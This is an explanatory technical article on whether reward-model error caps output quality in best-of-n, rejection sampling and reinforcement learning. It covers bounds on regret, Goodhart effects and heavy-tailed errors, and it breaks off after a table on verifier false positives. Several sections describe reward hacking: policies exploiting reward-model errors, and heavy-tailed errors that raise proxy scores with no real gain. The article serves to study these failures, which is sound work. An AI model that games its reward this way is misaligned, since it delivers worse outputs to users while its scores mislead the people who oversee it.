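# Does reward-model quality limit reward-guided generation? The evidence on reward accuracy and output quality

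## Reward models, reward-guided generation and four meanings of "ceiling"

A reward model is a learned function that scores how good a response to a prompt is. Developers train reward models because nobody can write down a rule for a helpful answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. Reward-guided generation covers both searching a language model's possible responses for ones with high scores and training the language model to produce them.

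Reward-model scores contain errors. Searching for high scores finds both good responses and ones whose scores are too high, so the errors may limit how much the output can improve. People usually describe this by saying that the reward model sets a ceiling on quality. That phrase can mean at least four different claims, and evidence that settles one is often irrelevant to the others.

### Training on preferences

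A reward model is trained on comparisons in which annotators read two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives an example from a public dataset of human feedback. Asked who is president of South Africa, one language model answered Jacob Zuma, and another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added that such facts change. The annotator chose the second answer.

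To turn choices into scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It assumes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of an annotator preferring $y_w$ to $y_l$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))}}$$

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible under this formula, in practice by maximising their average log-probability. The reward model is often a pretrained language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number.

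Because the formula uses only the gaps between scores, adding ten points to every score changes nothing. The two responses in a comparison also share a prompt, so the comparisons do not directly determine how a score on one prompt relates to a score on another. This does not affect the ranking of answers to a single prompt, but it matters more to anyone who applies the same pass mark to every prompt.

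The standard test of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of response pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the response already known to be better. Guessing gets 50%. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the probability that the score gap and the true quality gap have the same sign, for pairs drawn from a stated distribution. The distribution matters because accuracy measured on other models' responses can be misleading about the responses that a particular language model will produce. Accuracy does not depend on the size of the score gap, so a reward model that scores good responses only slightly above bad ones can have the same accuracy as one that separates them widely.

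### Using the score

The true reward is what people want from the output, such as agreement with human preference or a proof that passes a checker. The proxy reward is the score that the reward model gives, and the method can optimise only this score.

The simplest method, best-of-n, draws n responses from the base model (the language model before anyone applies a reward to it), scores them all, and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. In an invented example, a user asks when a train arrives if it leaves at 14:40 and the journey takes 95 minutes, and the base model produces four candidates.

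| Candidate | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| A: "16:15", with one line of correct working | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| B: tidy step-by-step working that ends at 16:05 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| C: "16:05", with no working | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| D: a refusal to answer | 0.1 | −0.4 |

Best-of-4 returns B, which is wrong, even though the reward model orders five of the six possible pairs correctly, an accuracy of 83%. Its one mistake is on the pair that decides the outcome, A and B. If it had swapped C and D instead, its accuracy would be the same and best-of-4 would return A. With a reward model that ranked A first and the other three in reverse order, best-of-4 would also return A, although the model would get only three of the six pairs right, the accuracy expected from random guessing.

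Rejection sampling draws responses one at a time and stops at the first that passes an acceptance rule, such as a score above some threshold. The rule can also be random, with a higher chance of acceptance for a higher score. Confusingly, some papers, including *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), use "rejection sampling" as another name for best-of-n.

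Guided decoding scores unfinished text and uses the scores to guide the choice of the next token (a word or piece of a word) or the next reasoning step. It therefore needs scores that are meaningful for partial text. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of methods that learn from rewards, distinguishes outcome reward models, which score a whole response, from process reward models, which score the intermediate steps of a solution.

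Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. The model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the quantity they maximise is

$$\text{expected proxy reward} \; - \; \tau \cdot D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

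Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the language model may drift far from $\pi_0$ and exploit weaknesses in the reward model.

### How far the output has moved

The penalty term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Each response sampled from the new distribution has a ratio of its probability under that distribution to its probability under the base model, and the KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A value of zero means the two distributions are identical.

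Best-of-n has a standard value:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

To derive the formula, let $u$ be the share of the base model's responses that score no higher than a given response. Keeping the highest-scoring of $n$ draws multiplies that response's probability by $n u^{n-1}$, and averaging the logarithm of this factor over the responses that best-of-n returns gives the formula. The result is 1.84 nats at $n = 16$ and 5.91 at $n = 1{,}000$, so about sixty times as many draws add only about four nats.

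Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is in general only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Drawing more samples can at most make the good output certain, which is a move of log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value keeps growing with n. The formula is close to exact when every response is so improbable that n draws almost never contain a repeat. This is mostly true of long free-form answers, but not of short ones such as "yes" or "no".

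KL is also a poor measure for comparing methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for a comparable amount of optimisation, so equal KL does not mean equal optimisation against the reward model.

Coverage describes the base model alone, specifically how much probability it already gives to good responses. For tasks with right and wrong answers, researchers often report it as the chance that at least one of N draws is correct, which is $1-(1-p)^N$ if each draw succeeds independently with probability $p$. At $p$ = 5%, sixteen draws give 56%. Theorists tend to use a ratio instead. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) take a better comparison policy and average, over its responses, how many times more probable each one is under that policy than under the base model. If the comparison policy always gives one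 particular answer, and the base model gives that answer once in a hundred tries, this average, called the coverage coefficient, is 100. A larger coefficient means poorer coverage.

### Four claims about a ceiling

"The reward model sets a ceiling" can mean any of the following:

1. The plateau claim: as compute grows, output quality approaches a limit.
2. The peak claim: as optimisation continues, quality rises, reaches a maximum and then falls.
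3. The guarantee claim: for a given amount of reward error, no method can promise more than a certain quality.
4. The accuracy claim: a more accurate reward model always gives better output.

Performance can plateau without declining. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analyses a system that draws N answers, uses an imperfect verifier to accept or reject each one, and submits an accepted answer at random. A verifier is a reward model or test that judges whether an answer is correct. On any given task, success rises with N towards the share of accepted answers that are correct, and it never falls. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) had already modelled resampling similarly, with separate probabilities for accepting a correct solution and rejecting a wrong one. In practice, the plateau can be far below coverage. On MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems,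 Iyengar reports that majority voting over answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, stays near 43% while coverage reaches 98%. Majority voting is not a learned reward model, but it also picks one answer from many.

The peak claim describes over-optimisation, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) defines as a regime where raising the proxy reward lowers the true reward. Whether best-of-n enters that regime depends on the shape of the errors. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) treats selection as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. With few draws, the result depends on how often a correct answer outscores a wrong one in a pairwise comparison, but with many draws it depends only on the highest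 scores in each group. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers' scores vary more, then (for bell-shaped score distributions) accuracy first improves and later falls towards zero. Other combinations give steady improvement, steady decline, or a dip before a rise. In the train example, candidate B is the sort of response that causes a fall, because if it is rare, it will probably be absent from a pool of two but present in a pool of two hundred.

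An imperfect reward model does not have to produce either pattern. Gao and colleagues work through the case where the proxy reward equals the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting on the proxy then partly selects for noise, and if the two variances are equal, each extra point of proxy reward adds only half a point of true reward on average. But expected true reward keeps rising with the proxy, without a peak or plateau. Predicting either pattern therefore requires measuring what kind of mistakes a reward model makes, not just knowing that it makes them.

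The guarantee claim covers every possible method. Huang and colleagues prove that for any selection algorithm there is some combination of true reward and reward model, with a given average squared error, on which the algorithm falls short of a better comparison policy by at least a certain amount, which grows with the error and with poor coverage. More compute does not remove this worst-case bound, but the bound does not predict that a particular reward model will do this badly on a particular prompt. An observed peak does not establish the bound, because the selection rule may have caused the peak. The same paper proves that best-of-n can keep getting worse as n grows, limited only by the range of the reward, and then constructs a different sampling rule whose guarantee, for the same reward model, holds for any number of samples.

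Aouad and colleagues derive a related bound in a simplified model with normally distributed rewards. The KL budget and the number of preference comparisons set this bound, whatever reward model one fits to the comparisons. This type of bound concerns how much information the data contain, which is different from the error of any one reward model.

The train example already shows that accuracy is not always the ceiling for best-of-n, and Razin and colleagues show the same for reinforcement learning. They prove that a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still give the base model's likely responses almost identical scores. The training signal then nearly vanishes, and true reward can rise arbitrarily slowly, while a much less accurate reward model with wider gaps between scores raises it sooner. They also prove that the better choice of reward model can differ from one language model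 to another. *Score × Decoder* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion in experiments without a learned reward model: a score's usefulness depends on the decoding method that uses it and on the language model's capability.

These counterexamples don't settle whether accuracy helps on average, which is a question for experiments. They also don't refute the plateau claim, because two reward models can each have a firm plateau even if the less accurate one's is higher. Conversely, even if every gain in accuracy improved the output, we still wouldn't know whether quality levels off or falls when the reward model stays fixed and compute grows.

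### The limit that belongs to the base model

Some shortfalls have nothing to do with the reward model. Selection cannot return a good answer that the base model never sampled. Best-of-n can raise the probability of any particular response by a factor of n at most, so even with a perfect reward model, an answer that appears once in a million draws has at best a one in a thousand chance of being the output at n = 1,000. Guided decoding and reinforcement learning can raise that probability further, because guided decoding changes the probabilities at each step and reinforcement learning changes the model's parameters. Both still start from the base model's probabilities, and the usual kind of reinforcement learning learns only from responses that the current model produces.

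Iyengar writes the chance of success as the chance that a correct candidate exists (coverage) times the chance that the system selects it if it does. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) also treats coverage together with the verifier's ROC curve, which plots the share of correct answers it accepts against the share of wrong ones. Either factor can fail without the other, and averages hide this. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves an average problem in Iyengar's MATH sample 27% of the time. If all problems were equally hard, ten tries would give 96% coverage. The measured figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Adding Gemma-7B, another small open model, helps less than one might hope because the two models' solve rates correlate at 0.80 across problems. With ten tries from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, even selecting with a perfect reward model would miss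 39% of the problems. With enough samples to bring coverage to 98%, nearly all of the shortfall under majority voting comes from selection.

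## What statistical theory proves about reward error and output quality

Poor coverage by the base model and error in the reward model can each reduce output quality. Huang and colleagues study how much quality any method can guarantee given both.

The setting has a single prompt. An algorithm draws any number of responses from the base model and returns a single response. It has access to each draw's proxy reward and probability under the base model, but not to the true reward. Best-of-n and rejection sampling both fit this description.

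They measure the reward model's error by the mean squared difference between the proxy reward $\hat r$ and the true reward $r^*$, averaged over the base model's own responses:

$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\big[(\hat r(y) - r^*(y))^2\big]$$

If scores are typically off by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, then $\varepsilon = 0.05$. This error is averaged over the base model's responses, so a response that the model almost never produces barely affects it, however wrong its score is. As in the previous section, the coverage coefficient $C$ is how many times more likely a better comparison policy is than the base model to produce a given response, averaged over the comparison policy's responses. Regret is the comparison policy's average true reward minus the average true reward of the algorithm's output.

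### A floor under every algorithm's regret

Huang and colleagues prove that for any algorithm, and any value of $C$ from 16 up to the largest the base model allows, there is a true reward, a reward model with error $\varepsilon$ and a comparison policy with a coverage coefficient of at most $C$ such that

$$\text{regret} \;\geq\; \tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C \cdot \varepsilon^2}$$

Drawing more samples does not lower the floor. With $C = 16$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the floor is $\tfrac14 \times 4 \times 0.05 = 0.05$. With $C = 100$ and the same $\varepsilon$, it is 0.125.

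A hypothetical example shows why a better algorithm would not help. Suppose the base model's responses fall into sixteen equally likely groups, and the reward model scores every response 0.5. The true value is 0.7 for responses in one group and 0.5 for all the others. The mean squared error is $\tfrac{1}{16} \times 0.2^2 = 0.0025$, so $\varepsilon = 0.05$. A policy that answers only from the good group has $C = 16$ and earns 0.7. The reward model's scores don't distinguish the good group from the others. Any algorithm picks from at least one group no more than one time in sixteen, and if that group is the good one, the algorithm's average reward is at most 0.5125. Its regret is then at least 0.1875, well above the general floor.

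The average error is small here because the misjudged group is small, but the comparison policy uses only that group. In general, an error of size $\delta$ on a fraction $1/C$ of the responses adds $\delta^2/C$ to the mean squared error. A root-mean-square error of $\varepsilon$ over all responses therefore allows an error of $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$ on the responses the comparison policy uses, which explains the form of the floor.

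This is a worst-case result. At least one reward model with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ forces the loss, but not all of them do. A reward model that adds exactly 0.05 to every true reward also has $\varepsilon = 0.05$, yet it ranks every response correctly, so best-of-n does as well as it would with the true rewards. Huang and colleagues accept that mean squared error may not be the tightest measure of reward error and that their bounds may be conservative. They also plotted the scores that four reward models gave to one small model's answers to a single school mathematics problem. With the best of the four, the highest-scoring wrong answer scored below the highest-scoring correct one, so best-of-n with enough draws would always return a correct answer to that problem. A single problem is weak evidence of how often this happens, but it shows that an imperfect reward model is sometimes good enough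 for perfect selection.

No proof could raise this worst-case floor on regret by more than a constant factor, though, because the sampling rule that Huang and colleagues construct (a form of pessimism about unusual responses) has regret within that factor of the floor when well tuned.

### What best-of-n can guarantee

Best-of-n has a weaker guarantee. Once $n$ is somewhat larger than $C$, Huang and colleagues show that its regret is at most a constant times

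$$R_{\max} \cdot \frac{C \log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{n} \;+\; \sqrt{n \cdot \varepsilon^2}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the top of the reward scale.

The term with $C/n$ is the loss from not having drawn a good enough response, and it falls as $n$ grows. The term $\sqrt{n \cdot \varepsilon^2}$ is the loss from selecting on reward errors, and it rises with $n$. Best-of-n can multiply the probability of any response by at most $n$. If all the badly scored responses become $n$ times as likely, the mean squared error on the returned response is $n\varepsilon^2$, so the typical error is $\sqrt{n \cdot \varepsilon^2}$.

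The best $n$ balances the two terms in the bound. Suppose $C = 16$, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $R_{\max} = 1$, and set the logarithm and the hidden constant to 1, so only comparisons between the results are meaningful. The bound is 1.2 at $n = 16$, falls to its minimum of 0.65 near $n = 74$, and rises to 1.6 at $n = 1{,}000$. If the reward model's error is ten times smaller ($\varepsilon = 0.005$), the best $n$ is about 345, where the bound is 0.14.

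The tenfold cut in error improved the best-of-n guarantee by a factor of 4.6 (ten to the power of two thirds), while the lower bound for all algorithms fell by a factor of ten, because the guarantee scales as $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ and the lower bound scales as $\varepsilon$. A tighter proof could not close this gap. Huang and colleagues construct cases with good coverage where the regret of best-of-n grows like $\sqrt{n \cdot \varepsilon^2}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, and they show that for every $n$ there is a case where the regret is at least about $\varepsilon^{2/3}$. So in the worst case, best-of-n does not reach the lower bound even when $n$ is chosen with exact knowledge of $C$ and $\varepsilon$.

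The value of $n$ sets how widely the method searches for a good response. It is also the only limit on how far the method can move towards rare responses, where large errors add little to the average error, so a user can't widen the search without loosening that limit. In practice it may also be impossible to tell where the turning point is, especially for an individual prompt, because the user sees only the proxy reward, which keeps rising as $n$ grows.

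Best-of-n does better under a stricter kind of coverage. Let $C_\infty$ be the largest factor by which the comparison policy raises the probability of any response, whereas $C$ is the average factor. If $n$ is at least $C_\infty$, the loss from drawing too few samples falls exponentially in $n/C_\infty$, much faster than $C/n$. A modest $n$ then suffices, and the guarantee becomes roughly $\sqrt{C_\infty \cdot \varepsilon^2}$, which is proportional to $\varepsilon$, as the floor is.

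How much this helps depends on the gap between $C_\infty$ and $C$. For example, a comparison policy might nearly always give an answer that the base model gives half the time, but once in a thousand tries give an answer that the base model gives once in a million. Its $C$ is then about 3 and its $C_\infty$ is 1,000. Huang and colleagues expect $C_\infty$ to be much larger than $C$ in general.

The gap disappears for tasks where an answer is either right or wrong. The best policy gives only correct answers, in the same relative proportions as the base model. If the base model is right 5% of the time, this policy makes every correct answer 20 times as likely, so $C$ and $C_\infty$ are both 20. Well-tuned best-of-n is then close to the best any method can guarantee. Huang and colleagues suspect this is why their more sophisticated rule did not clearly beat tuned best-of-n on mathematics and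 multiple-choice benchmarks, all of which mark answers as right or wrong.

The standard KL penalty does not close the gap either. The policy that maximises proxy reward minus a KL penalty multiplies each response's probability by an exponential function of its score. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier proof that this policy can fail to meet the guarantee proportional to $\varepsilon$, whatever the penalty's strength.

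### Counting wins instead of averaging reward

The conclusion that best-of-n is suboptimal depends on measuring reward error by squared distance and output quality by average reward. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that neither measure suits how people build and judge these systems. Annotators only compare responses, so it is doubtful that a true numerical reward exists beyond a ranking of the responses. Multiplying every score by ten does not change which response best-of-n picks, but it greatly changes the squared error.

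They measure the reward model by its pairwise error $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}$, the share of pairs of base-model responses that it orders differently from the true reward. A tie in only one of the two orderings counts as half an error. Without ties, $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}$ is one minus pairwise accuracy. They measure the output by its win rate, the chance that it beats a fresh response from the base model. Regret is now the comparison policy's win rate minus the algorithm's.

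For best-of-n, they show that this regret is at most a constant times

$$n \cdot \varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}} \cdot \log(1/\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}) \;+\; \mathcal{E}_M, \qquad M = \frac{n}{\log(1/\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}})}$$

$\mathcal{E}_M$ is the share of its probability that the comparison policy would lose if each response's probability were capped at $M$ times its probability under the base model. Suppose the comparison policy always gives the same answer, and the base model gives that answer 1% of the time. If $M = 50$, the answer's probability is capped at 50%, so the policy loses half of its probability. If $M$ is 100 or more, it loses nothing.

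As in the earlier bound, one term falls with $n$ and the other rises because best-of-n makes misjudged responses up to $n$ times more likely. The difference is in the matching lower bound, where Sriraman and Block prove that every algorithm has cases where its regret is at least about $M\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}} + \mathcal{E}_M$, even when $M$ is chosen to minimize this sum. Best-of-n with the right $n$ comes within a logarithmic factor of that. By this standard it is essentially optimal, and more elaborate selection rules can improve little on its guarantee.

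The two papers are consistent because a small pairwise error does not imply a small squared error, or vice versa. A reward model that doubles every true reward has no pairwise error but a large squared error. For the reverse, Sriraman and Block construct a case where a fraction $p$ of responses have the top reward and the rest are almost tied. Tiny random noise in the scores then scrambles the order of the near-ties. With $p = 0.1$, the pairwise error is at least 20% even as the squared error shrinks towards zero.

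The measures of output quality, average reward and win rate, also differ. In the hard cases for average reward, a small set of responses has very high true reward, but the base model rarely gives them. Missing these responses lowers the average a lot but barely affects the win rate, because a response that is a thousand times better than the alternative still wins only one comparison. Sriraman and Block also prove that if rewards have no upper limit, the pairwise error can shrink to zero while regret in average reward is arbitrarily large. When answers are simply right or wrong, the two measures agree up to a constant factor, and both papers find that tuned best-of-n is close to optimal.

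Which result is more useful depends on how harmful failures can be. Win rate is a reasonable target for a chatbot if people only care which answer they prefer. It is a poor target if some failures are far worse than others, because a dangerous answer and a slightly clumsy one each count as one loss. A system that gives a slightly better answer 99 times out of 100 and a disastrous one the other time can have a win rate of 99%.

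The optimality result is also weaker in practice than its name suggests. Ignoring constants and logarithms, best-of-n needs about a hundred draws to compete with a policy that always gives a one-in-a-hundred answer, so the bound on the loss in win rate from selecting on errors is about $100\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}$. With 99.9% pairwise accuracy the bound is 0.1, which is useful, but with 98% accuracy it is 2, which guarantees nothing because a win rate can't exceed 1. If the win rate is measured against some other model, as in several chatbot benchmarks, the bound grows by the largest factor by which that model raises the probability of any response above the base model's. The choice of $n$ also still matters, because under both measures the worst case for best-of-n gets worse once $n$ is too large.

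### Two reward models compared

These bounds describe the worst reward model with a given average error. The following example uses invented numbers for two specific reward models, which are simple enough that we can calculate what best-of-n does with each.

Reward model A correctly scores 99% of the base model's responses, whose true rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. It gives its highest scores to the remaining 1%, which all have a true reward of 0.

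A mistake occurs only when a pair contains exactly one worthless response, which happens in $2 \times 0.01 \times 0.99 = 1.98\%$ of pairs. A's pairwise accuracy is therefore about 98%. If none of the $n$ draws is worthless, best-of-n returns the best of $n$ evenly spread rewards, which averages $n/(n+1)$. If even one is worthless, best-of-n returns it and earns 0. The expected true reward is

$$0.99^n \cdot \frac{n}{n+1}$$

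Reward model B is much cruder. True rewards follow a normal distribution, and B's score is the true reward plus independent normal noise with the same variance, which makes its pairwise accuracy exactly 75%. For comparison, an output's quality percentile is the share of base-model responses that it beats. If the best of $n$ standard normal draws is $m$, the expected percentile of B's choice is $\Phi(m/\sqrt{3})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Averaging over $m$ gives the figures below.

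| Draws $n$ | A: expected true reward | B: expected quality percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 30 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 0.97 |

The formula gives A the same peak value at $n = 9$ and $n = 10$, and B overtakes A at about $n = 13$. Using percentiles for A as well would change little, since its expected percentile at $n = 100$ is 0.37. This means that with a reward model that ranks about 98% of pairs correctly, best-of-100 loses nearly two thirds of its comparisons against a single unselected response.

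A also has the smaller squared error. If it gives the worthless responses a score of 1, its mean squared error is about 12% of the variance of the true reward, against 100% for B. Rescaling B's scores optimally would reduce its error only to 50%. Both standard measures therefore rank A above B, and A gives the better output for $n$ up to about a dozen. At larger $n$, the location of the errors matters more than their average size, because all of A's errors are in the responses it ranks highest, and best-of-n returns those responses.

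A bound that uses the largest error avoids this problem. If no score is wrong by more than $\delta$, the response with the highest score is at most $2\delta$ worse than the best candidate, however many candidates there are. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) derives a regret bound for best-of-n from the largest error, and that bound stays finite as $n$ grows. However, limiting the largest error is a much stronger assumption than limiting the average. Nobody can check the score of every possible response, and for A the largest error is 1, the whole width of the scale.

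### Harmless noise and heavy tails

B's errors are an example of what Gao and colleagues call regressional Goodhart. Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of agents, lists four mechanisms behind the law, taken from Manheim and Garrabrant, and describes the regressional one as seemingly the easiest to beat. Regressional Goodhart arises whenever the proxy is imperfectly correlated with the goal, as when a basketball team drafts players by height alone. The tallest candidates will on average be good players, but not as good as one would guess from their height.

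With independent normal noise, only part of any gain in proxy reward is real. The formula that Gao and colleagues give puts that part at

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}$$

where the two symbols stand for the variance of the true reward and the variance of the noise. For B it is one half. The response that best-of-10 selects has an average score of 2.18 and an average true reward of 1.09, in standard deviations of the true reward. For best-of-100 the figures are 3.55 and 1.77.

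*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses the fact that when true rewards are normal, the best of $n$ responses lies on average $M_n$ standard deviations above the mean. Here $M_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws, which is close to $\sqrt{2 \log n}$ for large $n$. A perfect reward model would select this best response. With B, the selected response lies on average $M_n/\sqrt{2}$ standard deviations above the mean, so the noise reduces the possible gain by 29% at every $n$.

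A Bayesian estimate would correct for the noise by shrinking each score towards the average. If all scores are equally noisy, this leaves the ranking unchanged because they all shrink in the same proportion. Shrinkage can help only if one knows which scores are noisier than others.

B's steady improvement depends on how the errors are distributed. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the outcome can be completely different if the errors are heavy-tailed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $t$, so extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution.

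If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with a KL divergence from the base model arbitrarily close to zero, so limiting KL divergence does not limit the average proxy reward. For example, if the chance of a score above $t$ is $1/t^3$, a policy that raises the chance of a score above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1%, and otherwise leaves the base model unchanged, gains about 15 points of average proxy reward. Its KL divergence is only 0.15 nats, less than the standard value for best-of-2. A policy that instead raises the chance of a score above a million to one in 100,000 makes the same gain with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats.

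If the chance of a score above $t$ were $e^{-t}$, which is a light-tailed distribution, raising the chance of a score above 1,000 to 1% would require a KL divergence of about 10 nats from the base model. With a light-tailed distribution, a small KL budget keeps the average score close to the base model's.

When the true reward is light-tailed and the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, some policies can raise their proxy reward with gains that are nearly all error. Kwa and colleagues show that as the KL divergence of these policies from the base model goes to zero, their true reward becomes no better than the base model's, while their proxy reward can go to infinity. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. The usual KL penalty does not rule out these policies.

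A similar result holds without a KL penalty, for rejection sampling that accepts only responses scoring above a threshold. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then, under a mild extra condition, the average true reward of accepted responses returns to the base model's average as the threshold rises. The score is the sum of true reward and error, and with such a heavy tail, a very high score most likely comes from a huge error on an ordinary response. If the error's tail instead falls faster than any exponential, as with B's normal noise, the average true reward grows without limit, provided the true reward itself has no upper limit.

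These theorems concern limits and the existence of bad policies, and they do not show that training will find such a policy. Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. They also point out that a bounded reward rules out the catastrophe. However, bounding the reward can cause harm when the real stakes are heavy-tailed, since a trading system with capped rewards has no incentive to avoid the largest losses.

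Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models, an OpenAssistant model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha, are heavy-tailed. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from a 7-billion-parameter chat model looked roughly normal, as did the OpenAssistant model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, but a base model that produces random tokens is much less realistic than a chat model.

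Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched directly for text with a high Starling score. The best string they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the chat model, and its probability under the chat model was about $e^{-1340}$. A policy that produced this string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of over 13 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02, whereas the exploit in the theorem achieves a large gain with little divergence. The evidence covers only two small reward models, and the search tried a tiny fraction of the possible strings. Light-tailed scores also do not strictly prove light-tailed errors, because heavy tails in quality and error could cancel out, although that would be unusual.

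Light tails are not enough by themselves, because the reassuring theorems also require the error to be independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which true rewards are normal and the scores are exact for any response more than one standard deviation from the average. Only the ordinary responses in between have noisy scores, and the noise is normal, averages zero and has a standard deviation of 2. A score above 6 then comes from an ordinary response about once in 800 draws, and from a truly excellent one about once in a billion. However strict the threshold, the accepted responses remain ordinary. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit of their average true reward as the base model's average. Direct calculation puts it one standard deviation higher, but either way it stops rising.)

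Reward model A violates the independence condition even more clearly, because all of its errors are on worthless responses. Its scores are bounded, so tail measurements like those Kwa and colleagues made would not indicate a problem.

In earlier experiments, Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall as optimisation continued, which independent light-tailed errors cannot cause. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors were not independent of output quality. Optimising for a high score may produce text with features that both raise the error and lower the quality. Kwa and colleagues do not test this, and they mention heavy-tailed errors in the earlier experiments' reward models as another possibility.

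### Errors that the test data miss

Every average in these theorems is over the base model's responses. In practice, developers estimate a reward model's error from a dataset that may contain responses from other sources, and reinforcement learning can move the language model far from both the base model and that dataset. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang, Abate and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for a given data distribution, a low enough expected error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed level of error, there are realistic data distributions under which a reward model with that error can still lead to a policy with high regret. Similar problems remain when training penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference policy.

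The reason is again coverage, this time by the data. Suppose one kind of response makes up 0.1% of the dataset, and the reward model scores it 1 when its true reward is 0. If every other score is right, the average absolute error is only 0.001. If the base model also produces such responses 0.1% of the time, best-of-10 would return one about 1% of the time, but reinforcement learning without a strong penalty for departing from the base model can train it to produce them almost every time.

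This pattern also occurs outside language models. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and Griffin (2023) optimised imperfect proxy rewards in a wide range of simulated environments and often found that true performance fell once optimisation passed a critical point. They also explain geometrically why this happens.

A larger test set helps, but it can still miss rare defects. Suppose the defect in reward model A affected one response in 10,000 instead of one in 100. A test on 1,000 pairs of base-model responses would have an 18% chance of including any of the worthless responses, and one misjudged pair would hardly change the measured accuracy. But best-of-10,000 would return a worthless response 63% of the time.

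## The limit that false positives set on tasks with right and wrong answers

Some tasks have answers that are either right or wrong, such as a math problem with a numerical answer or a program that must meet a specification. For these tasks, two error rates fully describe a verifier that accepts or rejects answers, and an exact formula gives the limit they set on output quality.

### The limit for one problem

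Suppose the base model answers a problem correctly with probability $p$. The verifier accepts a correct answer with probability $t$ (its true-positive rate) and a wrong one with probability $f$ (its false-positive rate). Each draw then has a chance $tp$ of being correct and accepted, and a chance $f(1-p)$ of being wrong and accepted. If a system keeps drawing until the verifier accepts something, the answer it returns is correct with probability

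$$\frac{tp}{tp + f(1-p)}$$

The formula does not include the number of draws because every draw comes from the same distribution. An answer accepted on the hundredth attempt is therefore no more likely to be right than one accepted on the first. Drawing more answers only makes it more likely that the verifier accepts one.

Iyengar gives the success rate for a fixed budget of $N$ draws, counting a run as a failure if the verifier accepts none of them. This rate is the limit above multiplied by $1-(1-s)^N$, where $s = tp + f(1-p)$ is the chance that the verifier accepts a given draw. The table applies both formulas to three invented cases.

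| $p$ | $t$ | $f$ | Success after 10 draws | Limit | Coverage after 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 78% | 79% | almost 100% |
| 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 86% | 89% | almost 100% |
| 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 25% | 32% | 99% |

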